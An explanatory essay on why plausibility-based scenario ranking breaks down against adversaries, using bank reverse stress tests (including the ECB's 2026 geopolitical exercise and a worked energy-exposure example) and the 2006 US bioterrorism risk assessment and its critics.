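# Why ranking failure scenarios by plausibility breaks down when adversaries choose them

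## Random hazards, adversaries and three uses of plausibility

Stress testing checks how a bank, a power grid or some other system would hold up under conditions much worse than usual. In an ordinary stress test, the tester picks a scenario, meaning a specified set of events or conditions, and works out the damage it would cause. For example, a family might suppose that one of its two earners loses a job, then check whether it could still pay the mortgage. A reverse stress test starts with the damage and looks for scenarios that could cause it. The family supposes that it has missed a mortgage payment and looks for possible causes, such as a lost job, or a cut in hours in the same winter as a broken boiler.

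In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran a reverse stress test on 110 of them. Every bank started from the same bad outcome, a fall of at least three percentage points in the ratio of its core capital to its risk-weighted assets, and devised a geopolitical scenario that would cause it (*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, 2026). The scenarios involved wars, sanctions, energy shortages, political instability and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East.

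Many combinations of events can produce the same loss, so anyone running such a test needs a way to choose among them. The usual guide is plausibility, meaning how likely a scenario is under a model of how events arise when nobody chooses them. This works well enough for a recession or a flood. But some of the banks' scenarios included events that somebody would have to decide on, and a cyberattacker does not choose a method at random. The attacker may take the cheapest or least guarded route, and may choose it because the defender ranked it low.

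People who work on counterterrorism, infrastructure, cybersecurity and the misuse of AI have all run into this difficulty, and most describe it in their own field's terms. No settled doctrine covers all four fields, so treating their experiences as one problem is an inference from separate cases.

### Hazards and adversaries

A hazard is a source of harm, such as a storm or a part failure, that does not respond to the defender's plans. A stricter building code means fewer buildings collapse in an earthquake, but it does not change when or where earthquakes happen.

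An adversary is a person or group that chooses among ways to cause harm and can take the defences into account. A burglar, for example, looks for an unlocked window. If the owner locks it, the burglar may try the back door, return in August when the family is away, or go next door. In computer security, the US standards agency NIST calls this behaviour "threat shifting". Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines the term as a change that adversaries make in their intent or targeting to avoid or overcome the safeguards they perceive, for instance by delaying an attack. The form that causes planners the most trouble is substitution, in which an adversary moves to another method or target when one becomes harder.

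Random hazards and adversaries differ in who or what causes an event, though the event itself may look the same. In NIST's example, an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut could each take a server offline. A log of past hardware faults is a decent guide to future ones, because hardware does not change how it fails when the owner buys a spare. A malicious administrator knows where the spare is and can change the attack to disable it too.

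Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, made the same distinction. Unlike a tornado, their attacker studies how the defender has spent money, infers what the defender values most, and uses that to decide where to strike. Real attackers vary in how closely they study their targets. A thief who tries every car door in the street behaves much like a random hazard, and past thefts may predict the next one fairly well.

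The best way to allocate protection can depend on whether the danger comes from chance or from an attacker. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) studied a planner with limited resources and several sites to protect. Against chance, the best policy was to concentrate on the priority sites where the resources had the highest impact, whereas against an adversary it was to spread the resources to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable site or sites. Similarly, it makes sense to protect a house against storms by putting good shutters on the side that faces the wind, but one superb lock does little against a burglar if the window beside it has none. The paper's result assumes that each extra unit of protection brings the same benefit as the last, which is seldom true of real defences.

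### Plausibility as a filter

Planners use the word "plausible" in three ways, labeled here for convenience as "filter", "ranking" and "weight". Adding an adversary affects each use differently.

A filter drops the scenarios that cannot happen and keeps the rest. New Zealand's central bank, RBNZ, used plausibility this way in 2024, when banks started from a set capital outcome, worked back to "a plausible scenario" and adjusted its severity until their models gave roughly that outcome. Nobody had to show that the scenario was likelier than the alternatives. The UK government also filters. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) introduces its public list of the country's most serious risks and describes each one through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, that means half the population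 falling ill.

A planner on a limited budget can treat a highly unlikely random hazard almost as if it cannot happen, but this doesn't work when an adversary can cause the failure deliberately. Suppose a waterworks has two pumps in separate buildings, and each breaks down on about one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns are independent, both pumps will be out on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years, and a planner can reasonably ignore the possibility. But a saboteur with keys to both buildings can disable both pumps on the same day. The one-in-a-million estimate assumes that the failures are independent, and they aren't when one person causes both.

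So plausibility still works as a filter if it is based on what attackers can do (the access, skill, money, equipment and time they can bring) and not on how often such an attack has happened before. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, observed that it is prudent to count a nuclear power plant in a region's risk even when nobody knows of a threat to it. Brown and Cox likewise pointed to US military analysts, who judge infrastructure against worst-case attacks based on the adversary's capabilities.

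A capability filter can also fail, because attackers hide what they can do and their capabilities change. The UK government's guide notes that AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the barrier to launching them, so planners may have to restore a scenario they rightly excluded a few years ago. The filter removes nothing if a nervous planner credits attackers with every conceivable skill.

### Plausibility as a ranking

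A ranking orders the remaining scenarios so that the likeliest get attention first. The Saudi central bank's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2011) requires banks to identify the scenarios "most likely" to make their business plan unviable, a phrase that modellers can turn into an exact mathematical search. In 2026 the ECB instead asked each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to its own business, which need not be the likeliest. ECB staff still considered likelihood by comparing the assumed shocks with the historical record, because a bank that needs a statistically implausible shock to reach the target either runs little risk or has a model that responds too weakly.

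Ranking by past frequency works for random hazards to the extent that the frequencies carry over into the future. The street that has flooded most often in fifty years is a reasonable guess for the next flood. With adversaries, past frequency records choices that people made against the defences of the time. If police figures show that burglars in a town nearly always came in through back doors, then back doors used to be the easy way in. Householders who read those figures and fit stronger back doors make that way in harder, which changes the conditions that produced the figures.

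Publishing the ranking can make matters worse. Brown and Cox imagined a panel of experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, judging by technical difficulty. An attacker who understands the list skips the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which are probably too hard, and carries out the one in the middle. The attacks the experts ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. Brown and Cox also described the opposite case, an attacker so unsure of success that they try whatever the defender has rated most likely to succeed. Any ranking then comes true, even one the experts generated at random.

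Both are thought experiments, and they show only that a ranking can fail in these ways. They also require an attacker who can see or guess the list, which secrecy would prevent. Secrecy would not fix a ranking by past frequency, though, because a burglar can notice a new lock without seeing the list. A defender who must set priorities can still rank scenarios by how few resources each would require from the attacker, or by how much harm each would do.

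### Plausibility as a weight

In the third use, the planner multiplies each harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £50,000 counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing £5,000. Probabilistic risk assessment applies this to complicated systems. Analysts break a failure into chains of events and give each event a probability. In a reactor, one chain might run from a leaking pipe to a pump that fails to start to an operator who misses the alarm. The analysts multiply the probabilities along each chain, multiply again by the harm at the end of it, and add up the results for all the chains. The method developed around reactor accidents, and Brown and Cox recount how US national laboratories proposed it for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

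For terrorism, the calculation usually takes the form of a short formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Willis and colleagues at RAND defined each term precisely. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. It requires both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack does damage, given that it occurs. Consequence is the expected damage, given that an attack occurs and does damage. For example, if a hypothetical stadium has a 1% chance of a bomb attack in a year, a bomber has a 50% chance of getting through, and a bomb that goes off would injure 200 people on average, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 200, or one expected injury a year.

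The formula is attractive because it puts an airport and an electrical substation on the same scale, and because governments can act on each term. Intelligence work reduces the threat, guards and barriers reduce the vulnerability, and emergency services reduce the consequences. Willis and colleagues recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security define terrorism risk this way. They also thought threat was probably the most uncertain of the three terms, since it depends on the goals, motives and capabilities of people who conceal them.

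Besides being uncertain, the terms depend on each other. Better barriers at the stadium lower its vulnerability, but they also give an attacker a reason to choose the railway station instead, which lowers the threat to the stadium and raises it at the station. An analyst who changes only the vulnerability figure will overestimate the stadium's remaining risk and underestimate the station's.

Even the vulnerability figure depends partly on the attacker's choices, as Brown and Cox showed. Suppose the chance of a successful attack varies from day to day. A patient attacker waits for a day when success is nearly certain, while an impatient one attacks sooner and fails more often. The probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" therefore differs between them, even though the barriers are the same.

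Weighting therefore works only if the probability of attack comes from a model of the attacker's decision that covers what the attacker wants, knows and has the means to do, and how the attacker sees the alternatives. An analyst can treat that decision as another of the defender's uncertainties or model it as a choice the attacker makes. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) compares methods of both kinds ("PRA" is probabilistic risk assessment). Brown and Cox criticize probabilities that experts simply assign to attacks, but they do not hold that modelling the attacker is impossible.

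According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials estimate the likelihood of storms and accidents from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they combine judgements of the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability into a single percentage. They then plot both kinds of risk on one chart of likelihood against impact. This is better than counting past attacks, because the percentage should fall as the target becomes less vulnerable. But the published method has no step for working out what the attacker would target instead.

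On the shared chart, officials judge the likelihood of attacks over two years and of other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. A 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year, and a 10% chance over five years is about 2%, so an attack and a flood in the same column are not equally frequent.

### Minimax and red teams

A defender who distrusts every estimate of the attacker's intentions can try to do without one by using minimax, which means choosing the defence whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a householder can afford either a steel front door or decent locks on all the doors and windows. With the steel door, the worst outcome is that a burglar comes in by a window and takes £8,000 worth of goods. With the locks, the worst outcome is that a burglar forces one of them and takes £3,000 worth before the neighbours notice. A householder using minimax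 would choose the locks, without having to guess which entrance burglars prefer.

The drawback of this independence is that the worst item on the list determines the result. If the householder adds a gang with a bulldozer, neither option helps and minimax can't distinguish between them, so it needs a sound capability filter first. Minimax can also direct money towards defending against an attack that is feasible and terrible but that nobody wants to carry out. Brown and Cox preferred a softer version. The defender sets out the whole range of attack probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know, works out the expected loss of each defence across that range, and picks the defence whose highest expected loss is smallest. This method still uses probability, but the defender no longer has to rely on a single estimate.

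None of this reasoning shows which windows are open. To find out, defenders use a red team, a group assigned to attack a system as an adversary would, with permission and within agreed limits. The householder might ask a locksmith friend to spend an afternoon trying to get in without breaking any glass. If the friend gets in within four minutes, the householder learns that a route exists and roughly how much time and skill it takes. A capability filter needs that kind of evidence, but the test doesn't show how often burglars will try. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a burglar could spend more than an afternoon or break the glass.

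## Bank reverse stress tests: searching for the likeliest route to a given loss

Supervisors began asking banks for reverse stress tests after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, which had exposed the limits of ordinary stress tests. McNeil (2012), in *Multivariate Stress Testing for Solvency*, listed the main shortcomings. Some tests shocked one risk at a time. Others replayed past crises, which could not cover new products and were not severe enough. Invented scenarios involved guesswork, and before the crisis senior managers were reluctant to accept the more extreme ones. In 2008 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, proposed that banks, insurers and some other firms consider the scenarios "most likely to cause their current business model to become unviable".

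Other supervisors took up the idea but did not all ask for the likeliest scenario. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, endorsed reverse stress tests in 2009. In the passage that Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) quote in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, the Committee asks what events could lead to a known bad outcome, such as insolvency, but does not mention likelihood. In 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors did expect banks to find the most plausible of the ruinous scenarios and have senior managers evaluate it, according to Grundke and Pliszka (2015) in *A macroeconomic reverse stress test*.

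Researchers who wanted to compute an answer took "most likely" literally. As McNeil described it, the modeller in an ordinary stress test searches a set of plausible scenarios for the one with the biggest loss, while the modeller in a reverse test searches the scenarios that ruin the bank for the most plausible one.

### Deriving the most likely loss scenario

Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, stated the problem precisely. Let z be a list of changes in market factors, such as prices and interest rates. Let L be the bank's loss and ℓ the loss that the test fixes in advance. The most likely loss scenario is the z that solves

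maximise f(z | L ≥ ℓ)

where f(z | L ≥ ℓ) is the probability density of z, given that the loss is at least ℓ. A density measures how thickly probability lies around a point. Modellers compare densities because any exact combination of price changes, down to the last decimal, has a probability of zero.

Structural reliability engineers solve the same kind of problem when they look for the most probable way for a structure to fail, which they call the "design point". The analogy suits a bank to the extent that market movements, like wind and snow, occur independently of where the weaknesses are.

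A hypothetical bank loses €1 million for each unit rise in the oil price and €2 million for each unit rise in the gas price. Its exposures are c = (1, 2), and z lists the two price changes. Its loss in millions of euros is c′z, the sum of each exposure times the matching price change. The test fixes this loss at ℓ = 10.

The bank also needs a model of how the two prices move. Suppose their monthly changes follow a joint normal distribution with mean μ = (0, 0) and covariance matrix Σ. Oil has a variance of 4 and gas a variance of 1, so their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Their covariance is 1, which gives a correlation of 0.5, so the two prices tend to rise together.

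With a normal distribution, the density of a scenario depends only on its Mahalanobis distance d from the average:

d² = (z − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For a single factor, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several factors, d also accounts for how they usually move together, so a combination that goes against the usual pattern has a larger d. The density is proportional to exp(−d²/2), so the scenario with the smallest d has the highest density.

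Finding it takes three steps:

1. The loss must be exactly ℓ. If a scenario caused a larger loss, the modeller could move it slightly back towards the average, which would raise its density while keeping the loss above the threshold.
2. At the closest point, any small change that leaves the loss the same must also leave the distance the same. This holds when Σ⁻¹(z − μ) = λc for some number λ, so z = μ + λΣc.
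3. Putting this z into c′z = ℓ gives λ = (ℓ − c′μ) / (c′Σc).

The most likely loss scenario is therefore

z* = μ + ((ℓ − c′μ) / (c′Σc)) Σc

In the example, Σc = (6, 3) and c′Σc = 12, so z* = (10/12) × (6, 3) = (5, 2.5). Oil rises by 5 units and gas by 2.5. The loss is 5 + 2 × 2.5 = 10, and the distance is 2.89.

In the likeliest route to a large loss, oil moves twice as far as gas, even though the bank is twice as exposed to gas. The size of each move depends on Σc, which measures how much each price varies with the bank's loss. Oil's move is larger because oil is volatile and gas prices usually rise and fall with oil prices.

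Gas alone could also cause the whole loss. In the scenario (0, 5), gas rises by 5 units, oil doesn't change, and the bank again loses €10 million. The distance is 5.77, partly because gas has moved by five standard deviations and partly because oil has not risen with it. (If oil had also risen by 5, the distance would be only 5, even though the loss would be bigger.) The density at (0, 5) is lower than at (5, 2.5) by a factor of exp(12.5), or about 270,000, so a modeller looking for the likeliest scenario discards (0, 5).

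### Fat tails, thin data and the trouble with one scenario

Extreme moves in financial markets happen more often than a normal distribution implies, so modellers often use Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. Smaller values of its parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, make the tails fatter and extremes more frequent.

Glasserman and colleagues worked out how to estimate the likeliest scenario from past data when the tails are fat. They took the past periods in which the loss reached or exceeded ℓ and averaged the changes in each factor. This average is generally more extreme than the likeliest scenario, because it includes a few losses far above ℓ, while the likeliest scenario has a loss of exactly ℓ. For a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and a very high threshold, multiplying the average by (ν − 1)/ν corrects the difference. Market data often fit a ν between 5 and 7,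 which gives a factor between 0.80 and 0.86. If ν is 5 and share prices fell by 10% on average in the months with large losses, the likeliest scenario has them falling by 8%.

Fat tails change how unlikely a scenario is, but not necessarily which scenario is likeliest. Hurlin and colleagues showed that switching from a normal to a t distribution with the same Σ leaves the likeliest scenario unchanged. In the energy example with ν = 5, (0, 5) is only about 40 times less dense than (5, 2.5), compared with 270,000 times under the normal distribution, but the modeller still discards (0, 5).

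A shortage of data is harder to overcome, since large losses are rare by definition. Glasserman and colleagues drew regions around their estimates that were meant to contain the true answer 95% of the time. In simulations with five factors, the regions contained it only 25–31% of the time when the estimates were based on ten large losses, and about 94–95% of the time when they were based on 500.

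They also warned that relying on a single scenario, even the most likely one, can be misleading. One of their examples was a basket of currencies, half in British pounds and the rest split evenly between the Australian dollar, the euro, the Japanese yen and the Swiss franc. They set the threshold at the worst 5% of months between 2000 and 2011. In the likeliest scenario, the pound fell by 4.4% against the US dollar and the Australian dollar by 5.6%, while the yen rose by 1.0%.

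The rise in the yen reduced the loss. It was in the scenario only because the yen had tended to rise in the months when the pound fell most. The data were also consistent with a wide range of other movements in the yen. The paper therefore recommended exploring the whole region of large losses, and proposed generating new scenarios from weighted mixtures of past ones.

A portfolio can also lose money in two quite different ways. Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, studied real currency portfolios at a bank, using daily data from 2008 to 2020. One portfolio sometimes made large losses when the exchange rates for the Canadian and Australian dollars rose and sometimes when they fell. The second pattern appeared mostly in the winter of 2015–16 and from March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The density had more than one peak,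 and a search for the likeliest scenario would return only the highest. Zhou and Nolde therefore separated the data into the two patterns and searched each one.

Hurlin and colleagues suggested collecting every ruinous scenario whose density is close to the maximum, then choosing a short list, typically of 5 to 12, that differ from each other as much as possible. This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a second kind of crisis that is nearly as likely as the first. The list could include (0, 5) only if "close" covered scenarios with densities 270,000 times lower than the maximum.

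### Searching for the likeliest way to exhaust a bank's equity

Grundke and Pliszka applied the idea to a simplified model of an entire bank, which borrows short-term and lends long-term, in a paper published by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. They described each scenario with four factors: the state of the economy, the level of interest rates, the gap between short-term and long-term rates, and a hidden factor for credit conditions that the other three do not explain. A scenario counted as ruinous if the fall in the bank's expected equity plus the capital it would then need against further losses used up its initial equity.

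They had no simple formula like the one for z*, so they used brute force. They allowed each factor 17 values, from four standard deviations below its average to four above. For each of the 83,521 combinations, they simulated the bank's loans 1,000 times.

None of the combinations exhausted the bank's equity when its borrowers had a high credit rating (AA) and equity was 29% of assets. When the borrowers had a much weaker rating (BB) and equity was about 8% of assets, thousands did, with 4,253 in one version of the model. The most likely of these combined an economic downturn with falling short-term interest rates and rising long-term ones. Other versions of the model gave broadly the same result.

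In this test, higher long-term rates hurt the bank by reducing the value of the long-term loans it had already made. Higher long-term rates usually benefit a bank that borrows short-term and lends long-term, because it earns more on new loans.

The paper acknowledges that its model was estimated from only 28 annual observations, covering 1983 to 2010. Only one of the parameters describing how the factors depend on each other was statistically significant. The probability of each scenario also depended on how finely the factors were divided, so the paper used the probabilities only to rank scenarios.

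To find the 4,253 ruinous scenarios, Grundke and Pliszka needed to know how each combination of factors would affect the bank, but not how probable it was. They needed the factors' joint distribution only to pick the most likely scenario.

### When somebody chooses the scenario

The bank in the earlier example loses money when energy prices rise. Suppose a hostile energy exporter wants it to lose €10 million. The exporter can raise the gas price by closing a pipeline, which costs it €1 million in lost sales per unit of increase, or raise the oil price by cutting production, which costs it €3 million per unit.

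| Scenario (oil, gas) | Bank's loss | Distance | Density relative to the likeliest | Exporter's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2.5) | €10m | 2.89 | 1 | €17.5m |
| (0, 5) | €10m | 5.77 | about 1 in 270,000 | €5m |

The likeliest scenario would cost the exporter 3 × 5 + 1 × 2.5, or €17.5 million. The discarded one would cost €5 million, the least that could do the same damage. Each €1 million spent on gas adds €2 million to the bank's loss, while €1 million spent on oil adds only about €0.33 million. The exporter can close a gas pipeline and leave the oil wells running, so it doesn't matter that oil prices usually follow gas prices to some extent.

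The bank wrongly assumed that the price changes are a random draw from f, a distribution that does not depend on what the bank holds or who might want to harm it. The exposures, the threshold and the loss formula are still correct, and Σ still describes the months when nobody interferes. Better data would improve the bank's estimate of f, but an exporter who decides to attack does not draw the price changes from f.

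The bank therefore can't use the factor of 270,000 to estimate how often (0, 5) will happen. Under f, the chance of losing €10 million or more in a given month is about one in 500. If the exporter also had a one-in-500 chance of attacking each month, about half of all such losses would come from (0, 5).

The mistake also affects which exposure the bank reduces. Suppose it can afford to halve one of the two. Halving either one reduces the variance of its loss from 12 to 7, and the monthly chance of losing €10 million by bad luck falls from about one in 500 to about one in 13,000. A bank that considers only chance therefore has no reason to prefer either. But if it halves the oil exposure, the exporter can still cause the loss for €5 million by closing the pipeline, whereas halving the gas exposure doubles the cost of the attack to €10 million.

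The first of the two stages in Grundke and Pliszka's search is still useful against an attacker, because the bank needs to know which scenarios would ruin it, whatever their cause. However, the modeller must decide how far to look. A search that stops at four standard deviations, as theirs did, would never test (0, 5), in which gas moves by five standard deviations. That limit is reasonable for random shocks, since it covers more than 99.99% of the probability when the factors follow a normal distribution. Against the exporter, the bank would have to base the limit on how far the exporter can push each price.

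The example assumes that the exporter wants to harm this particular bank, knows what it holds and can move the prices. If any of these assumptions is false, f may be a much better guide. For instance, an exporter who closes the pipeline in a dispute with a neighbouring country might cause (0, 5) without having heard of the bank. The bank would still be wrong to rely on the old correlation between oil and gas, but nobody would keep looking for its weakest point.

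### The ECB's geopolitical test of 2026

The target in the ECB's 2026 exercise was a fall of at least three percentage points in each bank's core capital ratio. If a bank's risk-weighted assets stay the same, that means losing at least €3 of core capital for every €100 of those assets.

The ECB based the target on years in which an EU banking sector had lost capital, going back 15 to 20 years, a period that includes the global financial crisis and the euro area's sovereign debt crisis. The median fall was around 225 to 250 basis points, so the 300-point target was somewhat worse than a typical bad year. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support they had not already approved.

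Each bank could name up to five events as triggers. Besides a Middle East conflict, which for some included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, banks often named an escalation of the war in Ukraine, disruption to trade between China and the United States, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait. Supply chain disruptions were also a common choice.

Most banks expected these events to hurt them mainly through the wider economy. Borrowers would default, or interest rates would move in ways that reduced lending income. Loan losses were concentrated in sectors that depend on trade, energy and supply chains, such as manufacturing, transport and agriculture. Banks with large trading businesses also expected lower fees and trading income.

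The ECB concluded that banks generally understood how geopolitical events could affect them, but it found several weaknesses. In some scenarios, the effects did not fit the events the bank described. Some banks expected unrealistic business growth during the crisis. Several projected little strain on their liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets they need to meet withdrawals), even after losing a great deal of capital.

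Banks also described how they would respond, and many had the same plans. For example, 59% would suspend or cut dividends, and 40% would sell portfolios or other assets. The ECB noted that such measures may be less effective if many banks try them at once. A bank might struggle to sell loans that would find a buyer in a normal year if dozens of others are selling too. The result of each bank's plan therefore depends on what the others do, even though none of them wants to harm the rest.

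The ECB checked economic variables such as GDP, unemployment and house prices for shocks "beyond what is statistically plausible". The published results do not rank the wars, sanctions or cyberattacks by likelihood.

Searching for the most likely scenario is standard in the mathematical literature but only partly reflects what supervisors ask for, since the ECB wanted the most relevant scenario instead. Criticism of the reliance on likelihood therefore doesn't apply to all reverse stress tests.

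After the ECB announced its plans, Hurlin and colleagues reintroduced likelihood. They added a geopolitical factor to the economic ones and looked for the likeliest combination that would push a bank's capital ratio below a threshold. To measure the factor, they proposed an index based on how often major newspapers report on wars, military tensions and terrorism. They treated the geopolitical factor as an external random variable with its own variance and correlations with the rest of the economy.

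Their method gives a bank a consistent way to estimate which economic conditions would probably accompany a given level of tension. They did not claim that these conditions are a worst case, and they had not yet applied the method to real portfolios. A bank would need to correct the formula before using it to meet the ECB's target, because it treats 300 basis points as 3% of the initial ratio. As written, a bank that starts at 15% breaches the threshold at 14.55% instead of 12%.

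### Market shocks, wars and cyberattacks

Plausibility is a sensible filter for market shocks because GDP, interest rates and house prices depend on the decisions of millions of people, hardly any of whom are thinking about a particular bank's loans. If the bank sells half its mortgages, house prices will follow much the same distribution as before. Past data also help show which movements go together. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2025) gives the example of a 30% fall in US shares, which would be unlikely to leave bond yields, exchange rates and other markets untouched. A test that left them all unchanged would mislead the bank about its losses.

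Without a plausibility filter, a bank could find that it would fail if unemployment tripled during an economic boom. That scenario would cause the required loss, but preparing for it would waste money.

Banks may be able to exploit the choice of stress-test scenario even when no adversary controls the market. Glasserman and colleagues noted that when supervisors make some of a scenario's shocks too mild relative to the others, they implicitly lower the capital that banks need for the activities those shocks affect. Banks that can anticipate the mild shocks have a reason to do more of that business.

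The filter is less reliable for wars and sanctions because governments choose them. The historical record shows what governments did under earlier leaders, alliances and economic conditions, and there are few close precedents for events like a blockade of Taiwan. Hurlin and colleagues' newspaper index can detect rising tension, but a government may decide on an invasion before reporters know about it, or threaten one for years without acting.

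Governments also choose sanctions for their effect. A government that wants to put pressure on another country will look for goods that the country cannot easily buy elsewhere, and may restrict something other than gas if the country has stockpiled gas. The probability of a shock so depends partly on how much damage it would do. A bank that lends heavily to the industries most vulnerable to sanctions should be wary of an estimate based on how often those industries have suffered in the past.

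Still, governments rarely start wars or impose sanctions to harm a particular bank. A war in the Taiwan Strait would be deliberate, but those who started it would not have planned it around a Portuguese bank's loans. The bank can reasonably use historical relationships to estimate how such a war would affect interest rates and defaults, as long as it does not use them to decide whether the war can happen. The ECB's exercise allowed something close to this.

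A cyberattack on the bank itself is different, because the attacker can study that bank's systems and choose the weakest one. In the ECB's exercise, 86 of the 110 banks listed cyberattacks among the operational disruptions they might face, and 57 named them as the main one. But the ECB had asked about these disruptions separately, and they did not count towards the 300 basis points. Several of the other 24 banks included cyberattacks on outside infrastructure in their scenarios, which led to losses on loans. The capital calculation therefore covered some of the economic damage from cyberattacks elsewhere, but not the direct damage from an attack on the bank's own systems. Supervisors examine that risk by other means, including penetration tests.

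## The 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment and the dispute over attack probabilities

When the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk of bioterrorism in 2006, it asked experts to estimate the probabilities, including the probability of each decision the attackers might make. Bioterrorist attacks are so rare that DHS had no record comparable to the years of market prices a bank can use to estimate its most likely route to a large loss. Risk analysts then argued for at least five years about whether anyone should assign probabilities to an adversary's choices in this way.

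A 2004 presidential directive ordered regular assessments to guide defence spending, with the first due by January 2006. According to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), DHS looked at three methods in early 2005, had a panel of experts review them, and chose probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for reactor accidents.

### Terrorists' decisions as random events

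DHS kept the assessment classified, but the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review, explains how it worked. The analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that starts from a single point and branches wherever events could go more than one way. Each branch has a probability, which can depend on the branches before it, and each complete path is one scenario.

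The tree had 17 stages. At the first stage, the attackers' rate of attempts took one of four values. At the second they chose among eight kinds of target, and at the third among 28 weapons, giving 4 × 8 × 28, or 896, paths by that point. Twelve of the 17 stages represented choices by the attackers, and the other five represented the defenders' chances to intercept or detect the attack. The analysts treated all 17 stages as random events, assigning a probability to a terrorist's choice of target as they would to a pump's failure to start in a reactor study.

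Experts, mostly from the research contractor Battelle, estimated the probability of each branch and gave a range around it. A computer drew a value for every branch from these ranges, calculated the expected deaths, and repeated the process 500 times for each weapon. One weapon had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people, so it added only a few millionths of a death to the expected total.

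The main result was a ranking of the 28 weapons. For each one, DHS reported the average of the expected deaths and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It divided these figures by the total across all the weapons, so the 28 averages added up to 1.

A much smaller tree shows how this method handles a decision. Suppose terrorists might bomb an airport or a concert hall, and have a 50% chance of getting a bomb into either. A bomb would kill 200 people at the airport and 100 at the hall. Experts think there is an 80% chance the terrorists will choose the airport. The expected number of deaths from an attack is then (0.8 × 0.5 × 200) + (0.2 × 0.5 × 100), or 90.

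Engineers now discover that the hall's roof would collapse, so a bomb there would kill 1,000 people. The analysts correct that figure, and the expected number of deaths rises to 80 + 100, or 180. In the tree, the terrorists still choose the hall only 20% of the time. But if they know about the roof and want to kill as many people as possible, they will choose the hall every time, and the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 1,000, or 500.

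### The National Research Council's criticism

At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment. Its main objection, in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, was that the tree, like the one with the concert hall, treated the probabilities of terrorists' decisions as "independent of the potential consequences of the attack". If scientists found that a weapon was far more or less deadly than they had thought, the analysts would change the estimated number of deaths but not the probability that a terrorist would choose it.

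The committee held that the probability that an attacker would take a given course of action should be a result of the analysis. DHS instead asked its experts for this probability at the start, which required them to foresee the attackers' whole chain of choices, including what each choice would make possible later. The committee saw no evidence that they had done this. It also objected that the probabilities were fixed, although terrorists can watch what the United States does and respond. Even a single detected attack would make the figures obsolete, because the country would change its defences, as it had after September 11, 2001.

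As one remedy, the committee proposed turning the event tree into a decision tree. Wherever the attackers have a choice, the analyst calculates the expected damage along each branch and assumes that the attackers take the most damaging one. In the example, the probability of an attack on the hall rises from 0 to 100% once the analysts correct the number of deaths. The committee described the result as a conservative estimate of the risk that did not require predicting what terrorists would do. It also suggested red teams, game theory and optimisation models in which the defender and the attacker take turns.

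The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) listed other faults, including mathematical mistakes and models more detailed than the data could support. One mistake concerned repeated attacks. Suppose that after a first successful attack the terrorists have a probability λ of getting away with each further one. The expected number of attacks is then

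1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.9, they carry out ten attacks on average. The formula in the department's report gave 1.25, and a corrected version from Battelle gave 91.

The committee also wanted DHS to stop dividing every result by the total. Suppose one weapon has 30 expected deaths and another has 10, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If a new defence cuts both expected death tolls by two thirds, the shares stay the same. The shares can help an official decide which weapon to work on first, but not whether a defence against all the weapons is worth its cost.

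The committee concluded that the assessment should not be a basis for decisions until DHS had corrected these problems, and that DHS should not extend the method in its current form to chemical or radioactive weapons.

### What the department disputed and what it changed

In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) denied that the experts had ignored consequences. It said that before giving their judgements, intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' objectives and how they make decisions, and had considered what each attack might achieve. It also said that one committee member had agreed at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could sum all this up in one probability.

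If so, the 20% for the concert hall may have reflected the number of people a bomb there would kill. But nothing in the tree revises the 20% after the engineers report on the roof. Somebody has to notice that the figure is outdated and ask the experts again, and an outdated figure is easy to miss in a tree with thousands of probabilities.

DHS had a stronger argument against the committee's decision tree, which assumes that attackers know which choices will do the most damage. DHS thought this unrealistic for complicated weapons, because even the US government could not always predict their consequences after years of modelling. An analyst would need to know what the terrorists expect to happen, and DHS had no data on that. In the example, terrorists who have never heard about the roof would still prefer the airport, where they expect to kill 100 people on average instead of 50. A planner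 who assumed that they would always choose the hall might leave the airport exposed.

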